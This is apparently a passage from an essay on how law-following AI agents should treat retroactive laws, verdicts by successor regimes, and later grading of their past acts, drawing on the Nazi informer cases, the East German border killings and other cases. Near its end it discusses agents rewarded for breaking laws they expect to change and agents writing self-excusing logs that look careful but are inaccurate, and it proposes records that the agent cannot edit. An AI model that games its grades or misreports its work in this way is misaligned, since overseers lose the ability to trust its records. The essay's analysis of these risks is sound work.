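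The reply fails when a statute requires the act. If Palmer's statute required the agents to shoot, they would break it by holding fire, unless it was invalid. If it is obviously invalid, as an order to kill peaceful protesters surely is, the agents should refuse. If lawyers could reasonably disagree about its validity, an agent should stop before doing anything irreversible and pass the decision to a human official, who can ask a court for a ruling and be held responsible in court.

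If one soldier declines to do something a statute permits, another can take his place, but if a government's entire security force runs on copies of one model, a refusal by that model blocks the statute completely. This gives the company that trained the model something close to a veto over legislation. Unlike a court, the company would not have to hear both sides or publish its reasons.

Allowing such refusals only for grave and irreversible harms would limit this power, and so would requiring the agent to report its reasons at once so that the government could seek an urgent ruling. If a court with authority over the question upheld the statute, the agent could no longer refuse on the ground that it expected the statute to be annulled, and it would have to justify any further refusal openly on ethical grounds. A ruling from judges whom Palmer had installed for the purpose would deserve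 less trust, but an agent that disregarded it would be relying on the judgment of whoever succeeded her instead of the existing courts.

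## The likely verdict of a successor regime

President Palmer's courts may uphold her statute while she governs, but a government that replaces hers could prosecute the people behind the shootings. Her military AI agents don't face prison, but they could treat a likely conviction as a sign that shooting protesters is illegal today, whatever her statute says. German courts have twice judged acts that an earlier German government permitted, and lawyers still disagree about what those verdicts mean.

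### The grudge informer

In 1944 a German soldier, home for a day between postings, told his wife that he disapproved of Hitler and that it was a pity the assassination attempt of 20 July had failed. She had turned to other men and wanted to be rid of him, so she reported him to the local Nazi party leader. A military court sentenced him to death, but after a short time in prison he went back to the front. In 1949 West German prosecutors charged her with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, a crime under the German Criminal Code of 1871, which had stayed in force throughout Nazi rule. She answered that his remarks had been illegal under Nazi statutes, so she had only helped to bring a criminal to justice.

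*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) reports that an appeal court found her guilty because the statute offended the conscience of all decent people and so could not protect her. H. O. Pappe later pointed out that the court had accepted the statutes as valid and condemned the use she made of them. The case philosophers argue about is therefore partly hypothetical.

The German law professor Gustav Radbruch had already proposed a test for such statutes in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946). He argued that enacted law normally prevails even when it is unjust, because people need to know what the law is. A statute gives way only when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. If the lawmaker did not attempt justice and deliberately denied equality, the statute was never law. Radbruch thought this was true of whole portions of Nazi law. He admitted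 that nobody can say exactly where injustice becomes intolerable, and he wanted a higher court or the legislature to invalidate statutes, rather than individual judges.

Radbruch was writing about a different informer, a clerk named Puttfarken. A merchant had written on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. Puttfarken reported him, and a court had him executed. After the war another court convicted Puttfarken as an accomplice to murder, which implied that the judges who sentenced the merchant were murderers. Radbruch was less sure about the judges, and asked whether people trained to recognise only enacted law could have intended to pervert it. A developer who trains an AI agent to accept every enacted text as law would build an agent much like those judges.

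Hart thought the Nazi statute was law in 1944, however wicked. In his view, Germany could either leave the wife unpunished or pass an openly retroactive statute against informers. He called retroactive punishment odious, but thought such a statute would at least have made clear that Germany was giving up one principle to avoid something worse. Declaring that the old statute had never been law hid that sacrifice. He also thought anyone could understand the protest that a law is too evil to obey, whereas denying that it is law starts a philosophical argument.

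Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* that Hart had treated Nazi law as ordinary law with bad aims, when it hardly worked as law at all. The wife relied on two statutes. A 1938 statute imposed the death penalty for publicly undermining the will to fight. The husband had spoken in his own home, but Nazi courts regularly ignored the word "publicly". A 1934 statute covered private remarks only if the speaker should have realised they would reach the public, and its penalty was prison, not death. Fuller also cited the statute that retroactively legalised the killings of 1934. A government willing to do that once might do it again, which left every other law in doubt. He could therefore deny that the system was law without appealing to any higher law.

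Fuller too would have preferred a retroactive statute, because it would mark a sharp break with the past and keep the clean-up separate from the courts' normal work. Unlike Hart, he did not think the statute was needed to make a lawful act unlawful.

Suppose the wife had asked an AI agent in 1944 to draft her report, and the agent foresaw her 1949 conviction. For Radbruch, that verdict would correctly describe L(1944 | 1944) if the statute was intolerable. For Fuller, the agent should read the two statutes closely, since they may not have covered the husband's remarks. For Hart, a retroactive statute would change only L(1944 | 1949), so foreseeing it would not help the agent determine the law in force in 1944. Under all three views, the agent could have refused to draft the report, because no law required the wife to report her husband.

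### The East German border

About two and a half million people fled East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961. To stop them, the government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961 and fortified the rest of the border with mines and guns that fired automatically. West German prosecutors counted 264 deaths at the border, and another source counted 938. These figures, and most of what follows about the border, come from the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001).

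East German law on shooting looked much like West German law. The State Borders Act of 1982 allowed guards to fire to prevent a serious crime, and an illegal crossing counted as serious if, for example, it endangered life or several people attempted it together. But the act also classed shooting as the most extreme measure and required guards to preserve life where possible and give first aid. Their actual orders were to arrest "border violators" or "annihilate" them, and to protect the border at all costs.

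In December 1984 two guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, in the back as he climbed the Wall on a ladder. Nobody gave him first aid, and he bled to death before reaching a hospital two hours later. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only the amount of ammunition they had used. If a fugitive got across, the guards on duty could expect a military prosecutor to investigate them.

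Germany reunited in 1990 under a treaty that told courts to judge such acts by East German law, and to use West German law only where it was milder. In 1993 a Berlin court sentenced the former defence minister, Heinz Kessler, to seven and a half years in prison and his deputy, Fritz Streletz, to five and a half. Egon Krenz, who led the country for a few weeks in 1989, received six and a half years in 1997. The German courts had three different ways of dealing with the permission to shoot:

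- The Berlin court set it aside because the way the state used it was intolerably contrary to justice and human rights, which is close to Radbruch's test.
- The Federal Court of Justice held in 1994 that the Borders Act, correctly read in the light of the constitution and East Germany's treaties, had never excused the killings.
- The Federal Constitutional Court held in 1996 that the defendants could not use the ban on retroactive punishment to protect themselves.

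The Constitutional Court called the ban on retroactive punishment absolute, and accepted that it normally protects people who relied on a legal justification that has since been abolished. But the ban rests on the trust that people may place in statutes made by a democratic legislature bound to respect basic rights. East Germany had made killing a serious crime and then encouraged it at the border, so its leaders could not claim that trust. Once the court had rejected their justification, the East German law against murder applied. The court also thought that human rights treaties guide judges more precisely than Radbruch's formula alone.

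The difference between these routes matters to an agent deciding how to act. If the Federal Court of Justice was right, L(1984 | 1984) already forbade shooting Schmidt, and a careful reader could have known it. The Constitutional Court's reasoning could support a conviction even if L(1984 | 1984) had permitted the shooting, because it takes a defence away from the leaders without finding that they had misread their law. Predicting that court's ruling would therefore be a poor way to find out what the law was in 1984.

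The leaders took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found no breach of the ban on retroactive punishment. The court relied on East Germany's own law. The constitution protected life and liberty, and in 1974 the country had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that protects the right to life and the right to leave one's country. Under Article 95 of the criminal code, no one who violated human rights could plead a statute or an order in defence.

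The leaders said they could never have foreseen the trials. The court answered that their own secret orders had created the gap between law and practice, and that a practice which emptied the statutes of meaning was not "law". It added that East Germany's first freely elected parliament had asked for prosecutions in the summer of 1990, so a democratic East Germany would probably have held the trials even without reunification. In a companion case it upheld the conviction of an ordinary border guard, but three of the seventeen judges dissented.

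### A conviction that nobody could foresee

Lithuania went further when it judged the Soviet period. Religion Clause's *European Court Reverses Genocide Conviction For Killing of Lithuanian Partisans* (2015) quotes the European Court's press release, which describes Mr Vasiliauskas as a state security officer from 1952 to 1975. In 2004 a Lithuanian court convicted him of genocide for the 1953 killing of partisans who were resisting Soviet rule. According to the American Society of International Law, the Lithuanian court convicted him under a new criminal code that defined genocide to include destroying social and political groups.

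In *Vasiliauskas v. Lithuania* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held by nine votes to eight that Vasiliauskas's genocide conviction for killings in 1953 broke the ban on retroactive punishment. Lithuania's genocide provisions did not exist at the time of the killings, so the conviction could stand only if international law already treated such killings as genocide. The majority found that he could not reasonably have foreseen the conviction from the law as it stood in 1953.

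The vote shows how hard these verdicts are to predict, even for judges who have all the arguments. A commentary, *Vasiliauskas vs. Lithuania* (2016), reports that the dissenters thought the majority was too formal and unjust to the victims of Soviet repression. In *Drėlingas v. Lithuania* (2019), the court accepted a genocide conviction for acts against partisans in the 1950s, after Lithuania's supreme court had clarified its case law.

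The 2015 judgment rejected the charge of genocide but did not declare the killings lawful. An agent deciding whether to kill prisoners does not need to know which crime a court will name. But if the agent expects a conviction only because of a definition that a later parliament will write, it has learned nothing about the law in force.

### The argument for heeding a later verdict

The German cases suggest an argument that an agent should take successor regimes into account:

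1. Later courts have held that acts were illegal when people committed them, although the government of the day permitted them.
2. An agent can sometimes foresee such a ruling.
3. A court's ruling about the law of an earlier date is evidence of what that law was.
4. So a conviction that the agent foresees is evidence that the act is illegal now.

The courts were deciding whether to punish people, so using their rulings to guide an AI agent's actions extends them beyond their original purpose. Still, East Germany's automatic guns, which fired at whoever triggered them, show why the argument is attractive. If a law-following AI had controlled those guns and accepted its government's view of the law, it would have killed fugitives for years and found no violations in its records.

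Premise 2 depends on what "foresee" means. The European Court asks whether people could have known from the legal texts, with help from court decisions, that an act was a crime, not whether they could have predicted the fall of their government. An AI controlling the guns in 1980 should therefore have asked only how a later court would rule if there were a trial. It should have ignored how likely a trial was, just as an AI should ignore the chance of a lawsuit over the hidden log fire.

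Courts can also be too quick to find a conviction foreseeable. In *Jorgić*, an earlier genocide case that Galand discusses, the European Court thought a defendant could have foreseen, with a lawyer's help, a broad reading of the crime whose only support was the writings of some scholars. The legal scholar Kenneth Gallant warned that foreseeability of this kind "may swallow the principle of legality whole". The danger is greater with an AI agent, because it may have read all the published scholarship and could foresee almost any conviction if a published theory were enough to make a ruling foreseeable.

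Premise 3 holds only if the later court's decision depends on the earlier law. Suppose an agent thinks an order is equally likely to be legal or illegal. A fair but imperfect later court would convict in 90 per cent of cases where the act had been illegal and in 30 per cent where it had been legal. Learning that this court will convict raises the chance that the order is illegal from 50 to 75 per cent. If a vengeful successor regime would convict 95 per cent of its opponents whatever the old law was, learning that it will convict leaves the chance at 50 per cent.

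An agent has to predict a future verdict from what it already knows. In 1984 that would have been mainly the East German constitution, the Borders Act and the Covenant, which the agent could have read directly. Imagining a later court can help an agent surrounded by officials who all read the law the same convenient way, but it provides no evidence beyond those texts.

### Which successor?

An official in Lithuania at the start of 1940 served a government that would have several successors. The Soviet Union took over that summer, Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviets returned in 1944, and the country declared independence again in 1990. Each of these governments would have judged the same arrest or refusal differently. An agent told to heed "the successor" could not obey all of them, and choosing the next one, the last one or the one that lasts longest would be arbitrary.

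A developer could tell the agent to consider only a successor that respects the rule of law. That is roughly the position of the European Court, which speaks of a state governed by the rule of law judging crimes committed under a former regime. Judge Levits, in a separate opinion in the East German case, went further and argued that a democracy must use democratic methods of interpretation even when it applies old, undemocratic law. The agent would then have a definite standard, which is how decent judges would read today's law, but that standard no longer depends on who is likely to govern or on whether a successor ever comes.

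Without such a limit, the test helps whoever expects to win. A general planning a coup could tell the army's AI agents that his government will prosecute anyone who defends the elected president. If the agents put his chances at 80 per cent, they would have a reason to treat defending the president as illegal. As with the promised indemnity, acting on their estimate would also help to make it true, because a coup is much more likely to succeed if the army's agents won't resist it.

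The general would be relying on power and calling it law. Radbruch argues in his essay that power can force people to obey but cannot create an obligation or make a law valid. In a footnote, he leaves open how far a system that comes to power by revolution can become valid law. Whatever the answer, the general has not yet won on Friday morning, and the constitution he plans to overthrow is still in force.

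RFE/RL reports that Krenz called himself a victim of "winner's justice", since East Germany had allowed the shootings and West Germans were now judging them. But the courts convicted him under East German criminal law and gave him the milder West German sentence. That weakens his complaint, which would have been strong if they had convicted him simply because his side had lost. He did have a point about interpretation, because Levits conceded that East German courts would never have reached the same result from the same constitution and Covenant.

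The European Court ruled that the leaders could not justify their actions by citing their own practice. The same rule should apply to a successor government. If it regularly convicts its predecessor's officials, that practice alone does not show that those officials broke the law.

### Counting only norms that already bind

A narrower version of the argument avoids most of these problems by counting a foreseen verdict only if it would rest on norms that already bind when the agent acts. The agent must be able to name the constitutional clause, statute or treaty that the later court would use, and show that it is in force at that time.

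| Act | Likely later verdict | Norm already binding | Does the verdict count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting an unarmed fugitive at the Wall in 1984 | Guilty | The law against murder, the limits in the Borders Act, the Covenant | Yes |
| Killing partisans in 1953, charged as genocide of a political group | Guilty in Lithuania | None, on the European majority's view | No |
| Defending an elected president against a coup that succeeds | Guilty under the general | None | No |

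The coup leader gains nothing from this version, because his decrees do not exist yet. It also does not matter which successor the AI considers, since every possible successor has to judge by the same present law.

This version makes the successor's verdict largely unnecessary, because an agent that acts on the law in force must already follow any norm that is binding. That is an advantage, since the agent can explain its refusal without predicting the fall of its own government. Later verdicts are still useful as examples. They show that a published permission may be narrower than the orders given under it, and that a practice does not become law because every official follows it.

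The hard part is deciding whose reading of the present law to use. An agent that predicted the rulings of East German courts in 1984 would have concluded that the shootings were legal, since the practice bound those courts too. Its forecast should exclude judges who follow secret orders, as it excludes bribed ones. But dismissing all of a country's courts as captured is a very large claim, and a mistaken agent could use it to ignore any ruling it disliked. The claim is safest when the conflict is plain from published texts and the agent is refusing to kill someone. East German law itself provided for that refusal, since Article 258 of the criminal code protected soldiers who disobeyed an order that would violate international law or a criminal statute.

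A junior position is a weaker excuse for an AI agent than for a person. The guards were young men who had been through political instruction and feared the military prosecutor, and three European judges would not have upheld one guard's conviction. An agent can compare its orders with the constitution in seconds and has no prosecutor to fear. Radbruch would also have spared two executioner's assistants, one of whom took part in 931 executions within a year, because it was not their job to check whether a sentence was legal. A law-following AI can't use that defence, because its developers built it to check whether its actions are legal.

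### Regimes with nothing on paper

Judge Zupančič observed in his separate opinion that East Germany's leaders never wrote the guards' impunity into statute, probably because they wanted other countries to see a state under the rule of law. That omission was part of why they lost. If they had enacted such a statute, he thought, the case would have been different, and the court would probably have had to turn to a separate exception in the European Convention for acts that are criminal under the general principles of law of civilised nations.

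The narrower version therefore restrains a hypocritical government more than a frank one. If Palmer repeals the constitutional right to life, withdraws from the treaties that protect it, and passes a law plainly permitting the shooting of protesters, an agent may find no binding domestic norm against it. Levits saw the same weakness in the court's approach. He thought a new democracy's power to deal with past crimes should not depend on the wording of constitutions that dictatorships wrote for propaganda.

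International law fills part of the gap. Judge Loucaides argued that crimes against humanity were already established in customary law when the border killings took place, so the leaders were guilty regardless of East German law. An agent could rely on that rule even after Palmer's repeals, because a state can't abolish customary law by statute. But the rule covers murder as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and may not cover a single killing or a smaller injustice such as seizing an opponent's house. The agent would also have to decide what customary law requires today, which is difficult even for judges looking back.

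A developer could give the agent Radbruch's formula to cover the rest. The formula would have ruled out the worst Nazi statutes, including those that treated some people as less than human. But Radbruch did not trust individual judges to use it, and he admitted that its boundary is vague. Copies of one model would also repeat any misjudgment wherever they were used. Limiting the formula to killing and torture would reduce that danger, but it would leave people unprotected when a regime openly robs or expels them.

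Hart's way of describing such laws fits this situation better. The agent can say that the permission is valid under the law at the time and still refuse to act on it, because some laws are too evil to obey. Its refusal would then come from a moral limit that its developers set. They would have to set that limit before a government like Palmer's took office, since a government that can repeal a constitution can also order a company to retrain its model.

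## Judging acts already done

The judges who tried East Germany's leaders had to decide both whether the border shootings were illegal and whether a court could still punish anyone for them. Anyone who assesses a past act, including an AI system auditing old files, may face four separate questions:

1. Was the act lawful under the law as people understood it that day, L(a | a)?
2. Is it unlawful under the law for that day as it now stands, L(a | e)?
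3. Can a court punish anyone for it today, or make anyone pay?
4. Was the agent at fault?

Each question can have a different answer in the case of the café's gas heaters. The agent had them installed on day 10, and on day 20 parliament backdated its repeal of the permission to day 5. Suppose the agent copied another café's order without looking up the law, and the constitution forbids fines for acts that were legal at the time. On day 30 an assessor should answer as follows.

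| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The law as then understood | Lawful | The permission was in force on day 10 |
| The law as it now stands | Unlawful | The repeal reaches back to day 5 |
| Punishment today | None | The constitution forbids the fine |
| The agent's conduct | At fault | It checked nothing, and two weeks earlier the same order would have broken the old ban |

If the agent had read the official text that morning, only the last answer would change. A report with a single "violation" box cannot record these answers separately. The owner's insurer mainly needs the third answer, while a developer deciding whether to retrain the agent needs the fourth.

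### New statutes and old conduct

American courts have long repeated two maxims that seem to conflict: a court should apply the law in force when it decides the case, and the law disfavours retroactivity. The US Supreme Court considered both in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994).

Barbara Landgraf worked at a plastic-bag factory in Texas from 1984 to 1986, where a coworker repeatedly harassed her. A trial judge found that the harassment broke federal employment law. But that law then allowed remedies such as back pay but not damages, and the judge thought she had resigned for reasons other than the harassment, so she received nothing. In November 1991, while her appeal was pending, a new Civil Rights Act gave victims a right to damages and a jury trial, and she asked for both.

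The court refused. It held that judges should first ask whether Congress has specified which cases a new statute covers. If Congress has not, they should ask whether applying the statute would take away rights that someone had when they acted, increase their liability for past conduct, or add duties to a completed transaction. If so, the statute covers only later conduct unless Congress clearly intended otherwise. The president had vetoed a 1990 version of the bill, partly because it expressly covered pending cases, and the 1991 Act contained no such clause.

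The applicable date has to be decided separately for each provision of a statute. The right to a jury is a rule of procedure, so on its own it would have applied to any trial held after the Act, even one about earlier events. The damages clause would have increased what employers owed for past conduct, so it did not apply to that conduct. Courts also usually apply new rules about injunctions to pending cases, because an injunction governs future behaviour. An AI assessor that assigns one date to a whole statute will therefore misapply some of its provisions.

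Landgraf's case also shows that the first question is separate from the third. The harassment was unlawful in both 1985 and 1994, yet she could recover nothing. An assessor who saw only that the courts had dismissed her claim might wrongly record the conduct as lawful.

### When the later law is milder

Criminal courts in Europe make an exception in the defendant's favour. An Italian named Scoppola killed his wife on 2 September 1999, when the penalty was life imprisonment with daytime isolation. In February 2000 he agreed to a simplified trial, for which a recent amendment had capped the sentence at thirty years. *Scoppola v Italy (No 2)* records that a judge gave him thirty years on 24 November 2000, the day a decree restoring life imprisonment for such cases took effect. In January 2002 an appeal court changed his sentence to life.

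In 2009 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that courts must apply the lowest penalty under any law in force between the day of the offence and the final judgment (summarised in the Court's *Information Note no. 122*, 2009). In that case, an assessor who compared only the laws of 1999 and 2002 would have found life imprisonment on both dates. But a law in force between them set a lower penalty, so Italy had to reduce the sentence to at most thirty years.

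The court reasoned that a state should not go on imposing penalties that it now considers excessive. This reasoning concerns punishment, and nobody suggested that the killing had become less illegal. A milder law can therefore change the answer to the third question without changing the answer to the first. An agent that breaks a ban in May cannot defend itself on the ground that the fine fell in September.

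The exception does not cover procedure. In *Previti v Italy* (2013), a defendant wanted to rely on a new limitation period, but a transitional provision excluded cases that had already reached Italy's highest court. The European Court of Human Rights treated limitation periods as procedural and accepted that national courts may reasonably apply the procedural law of the time.

American federal law has the opposite default. Under the common-law rule, repealing a penalty prevented courts from imposing it for earlier acts. Congress has replaced that rule by statute, as the US Supreme Court noted in Landgraf. A repealed penalty now still applies to earlier acts unless the repealing act expressly ends it. Two agents assessing identical offences, one in Rome and one in Chicago, could therefore correctly report different penalties.

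### Officials and clearly established law

An American official sued for violating the Constitution can plead qualified immunity. This defence protects the official from paying damages unless the right at issue was clearly established at the time of the act.

In April 1992, police entered a house in Maryland to look for a fugitive and brought a newspaper reporter and a photographer with them. They found only his parents. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), the Supreme Court held unanimously that bringing the journalists into the house violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. But eight of the nine justices agreed that the officers did not have to pay damages, because no clear precedent had forbidden the practice in 1992.

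Immunity thus depends on the law at the time of the act, L(1992 | 1992), but only on the part that was settled. Even if a lawyer in 1992 had thought the practice probably illegal, the officers would still have had a defence. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), courts may dismiss a claim because the right was not clearly established, without deciding whether the official violated it. An assessor who reads such a judgment should record the act's legality as undecided.

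The reasons for this test do not apply well when a developer is deciding whether an AI agent was at fault. Courts protect officials partly because fear of lawsuits might make them hesitate to do their jobs. An AI agent has no such fear, and it can read every relevant precedent before it acts. If the developer excused every violation that no court had yet condemned, the agent could ignore strong warnings in the case law. Under a better test, the developer would ask what a careful reading of the available sources would have shown.

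### Amnesties and indemnities

The English constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey described an act of indemnity as a statute that makes illegal acts legal after the event, or frees people from liability for them. Making the acts legal changes L(a | e) but not L(a | a). Removing liability changes neither, and affects only whether a court can punish anyone or award damages.

Jamaica's legislature passed a statute of the first kind after Governor Edward Eyre put down a rebellion in 1865. The statute declared lawful what he and his officers had done in good faith to suppress the rebellion. A man named Phillips sued Eyre in England for assault and false imprisonment. The English courts rejected the claim in *Phillips v. Eyre* (1870) because the statute had retroactively made Eyre's acts lawful.

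South Africa chose the second kind in 1995, when it offered amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes of the apartheid period. The amnesty ended both criminal liability and civil claims, and the Constitutional Court upheld it in 1996 against a challenge by victims' families. It covered only crimes and civil wrongs, so granting it implied that the act had been illegal.

An assessor should report both an act's illegality and any later legal protection for those who committed it. Suppose President Palmer's military agents do shoot the protesters, and Congress passes the promised indemnity a week later. The assessor should report that the killings were unlawful on the day and that a later statute bars prosecutions and lawsuits. If the statute also declares the killings lawful, the assessor should add that fact with its date. If the report stated only "no liability", Palmer's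 party could remove the illegality from the record with a single vote.

Courts can also overturn amnesties. Argentina passed two laws in 1986 and 1987 that stopped most prosecutions of officers for crimes under its military dictatorship. Its Supreme Court struck down both laws in 2005, and trials resumed. If a file had recorded the legality of the officers' acts separately from their liability, only the entry on liability would have needed changing.

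### Judging with the outcome in view

To decide whether an agent was at fault, an assessor has to set aside what happened later. People find this difficult even when a judge tells them to.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city's new drawbridge. Keeping an operator there through the winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood that would do $1 million of damage. The city should therefore hire one if the yearly chance of such a flood exceeded 10 per cent. One group heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting before any flood. The others heard almost the same evidence presented as a trial after a flood, and were told to use only what the city knew when it decided.

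In the planning group, 6 of 25 students (24 per cent) would have hired the operator. In the trial groups, 29 of 51 (57 per cent) held the city responsible for not hiring one. The judge also warned about half of the trial students about hindsight and asked them to think how else events could have turned out. This made almost no difference. Of the students who were warned, 56 per cent held the city responsible, compared with 58 per cent of the others.

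The students decided alone instead of discussing the case as a jury would, and they received no instruction about the burden of proof. People may also be more inclined to look for someone to blame in a trial than in a planning meeting. Still, a gap of 33 percentage points is hard to attribute to these details alone. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists several other studies of hindsight bias in jurors and professional judges.

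The bias affects judgments of legality too. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment in which students and people on jury duty considered a claim that police had searched a home illegally. Participants sympathised more with the plaintiff when the police had found nothing than when they had found damning evidence, although what a search uncovers does not determine whether it was legal.

*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates two errors that can affect such judgments. Suppose an agent relied on a permission after estimating a 20 per cent chance that a court would annul it, and the court then did. An assessor with hindsight bias thinks the agent should have seen that annulment was likely, while one with outcome bias assumes the agent was careless because the outcome was bad.

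Outcomes can still be useful evidence. *Hindsight Evidence* criticises courts for failing to consider systematically whether an outcome is evidence of the risk beforehand or the quality of the decision. If an agent estimates a 20 per cent chance that a court will annul a permission, one annulment is little evidence that the estimate was wrong. But if a developer collects a hundred such estimates from copies of the same agent, and courts annul sixty of the permissions, the agent's forecasts were poor. Assessors can use outcomes to test many of an agent's forecasts together and still judge each decision by what the agent could have known.

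A language model has a further difficulty because its training data may include what happened after the act. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that is told it is September 2008 and asked for trading ideas. The model can base them on what it knows about the following months. The paper audits 15 models from seven companies for this problem. It also cites earlier work in which the risk-adjusted returns of AI trading agents fell by half on dates after their training cutoff. These financial tasks show that a model can use later knowledge, but not how often it does so when judging legality.

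Legal documents can also reveal the outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict the outcomes of British employment disputes from the accounts in tribunal judgments, which judges write after reaching a decision. The models relied heavily on a small set of phrases that revealed the result, and performed worse without them. An AI grader could find similar clues in an incident report written after a fine.

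Biased judgments may also be hard to correct in models. Asking a model for several estimates does not always remove bias, as the title of *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) indicates. There seems to be no published test of whether models judge an agent's legal compliance more harshly after a bad outcome. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same log with and without the later court ruling.

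Until someone does, the safest course is to give the grader only material from before the act when it judges fault. If the grader's training data might include the later ruling, a model with an earlier training cutoff may be better.

### Grading an agent's past work

Developers often use one model to grade another's work, and the grades may become training data. A grader can make the same mistake as the accountant's auditing agent by applying today's survey rule to applications from before July. Models tend to apply newer law, which makes this error likely, and training on the grades would train the next agent to require surveys before the law does.

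The opposite error, excusing an illegal act because the law has since changed, is more dangerous. Suppose a council lifts a ban on gas heaters in August. One café's agent waits for the change, while another café's agent installs heaters in April because it expects the ban to end. A grader who applies the law in force in September will mark both agents as compliant, and the second will look better because its café earned more over the summer. Training on those grades would reward agents for breaking laws they expect to change.

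To avoid this, each grade should include both an action date and an evaluation date. A grader judging how an agent behaved should normally use L(a | a), the only version the agent could have followed. A test of how well a model assesses old cases should use L(a | e). The answer key that Huang and colleagues built from Chinese judgments uses L(a | e), since it records which provisions courts applied years after the events. If a retroactive rule or a new interpretation appeared between the events and the judgment, grading an agent's behavior with this key would fault the agent for ignoring law that did not yet exist.

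Test questions need dates too. The answer to "Does a terrace application need a noise survey?" changes on 1 July, but a question about an application filed on 15 June and judged on 20 September keeps the same answer because both dates are fixed. The developer should also store the provision behind each answer, so that software can flag the question when the provision changes. Otherwise, if an agent's score drops in July, nobody can tell whether the agent got worse or the answer key went out of date.

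### What the log should hold

A grader can apply the right date's law only if it knows what the agent did and when. To judge fault, it also needs to know what the agent read. A useful log for the café's application of 15 June might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | Filed terrace application, 15 June, 10:42 |
| Version consulted | Terrace by-law as in force on 15 June, with a saved copy |
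| Time of consultation | 15 June, 10:40 |
| Pending changes known | Noise survey required from 1 July, adopted 10 March |
| Conclusion | No survey needed today |
| Advice to the owner | Any application from 1 July will need a survey |

Recording which version of the by-law the agent read, and when, shows whether it misread the current by-law or read an outdated copy. The developer would fix the first problem by improving the agent's reasoning and the second by improving its sources. The entry on pending changes shows whether the agent could have warned the owner. The log should also include failed searches, because a list of successful ones would not show that an agent took a risk by filing when it could not reach the council's website. An agent that sets thousands of prices an hour could use one shared entry for all the prices to which that entry applies.

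However, an agent could write these records to excuse itself. It might search until it found a convenient interpretation and log only that one, or list every bill before parliament as a pending change so that nobody could accuse it of missing one. This could happen without any intent to deceive. If developers reward agents whose logs satisfy the grader, training will favour logs that look careful, whether or not they are accurate.

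Keeping the facts separate from the agent's explanation would help. Software that the agent cannot edit should record every search, the text it returned and the time, and send a copy elsewhere before the agent acts. An assessor could then repeat the search in an archive that preserves the law as it stood at the time. The agent's reasons would still be useful, but the assessor should treat them like the statement of any interested party. If the agent works for a government, the copy should be stored out of that government's reach, because Palmer could order her officials to delete the original.

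Even an honest log may omit pending changes in the law because the agent chose not to look for them. The assessor should therefore ask what a careful search would have found on the day the agent acted, and count a failure to search against the agent.

AI graders may also handle incomplete logs badly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) had four models check whether documents were up to date, using an incomplete record. Models that relied on the record missed errors they had caught from the texts alone. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the models caught most of those errors again, but their false alarms also returned. They seemed to switch from trusting the record to ignoring it, instead of weighing it against the text for each item. The test was small, with 24 pairs in each comparison. As a precaution, a developer could have the grader judge the act first from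 the dated legal texts and then again with the log, and have a person review any case where the two verdicts differ.
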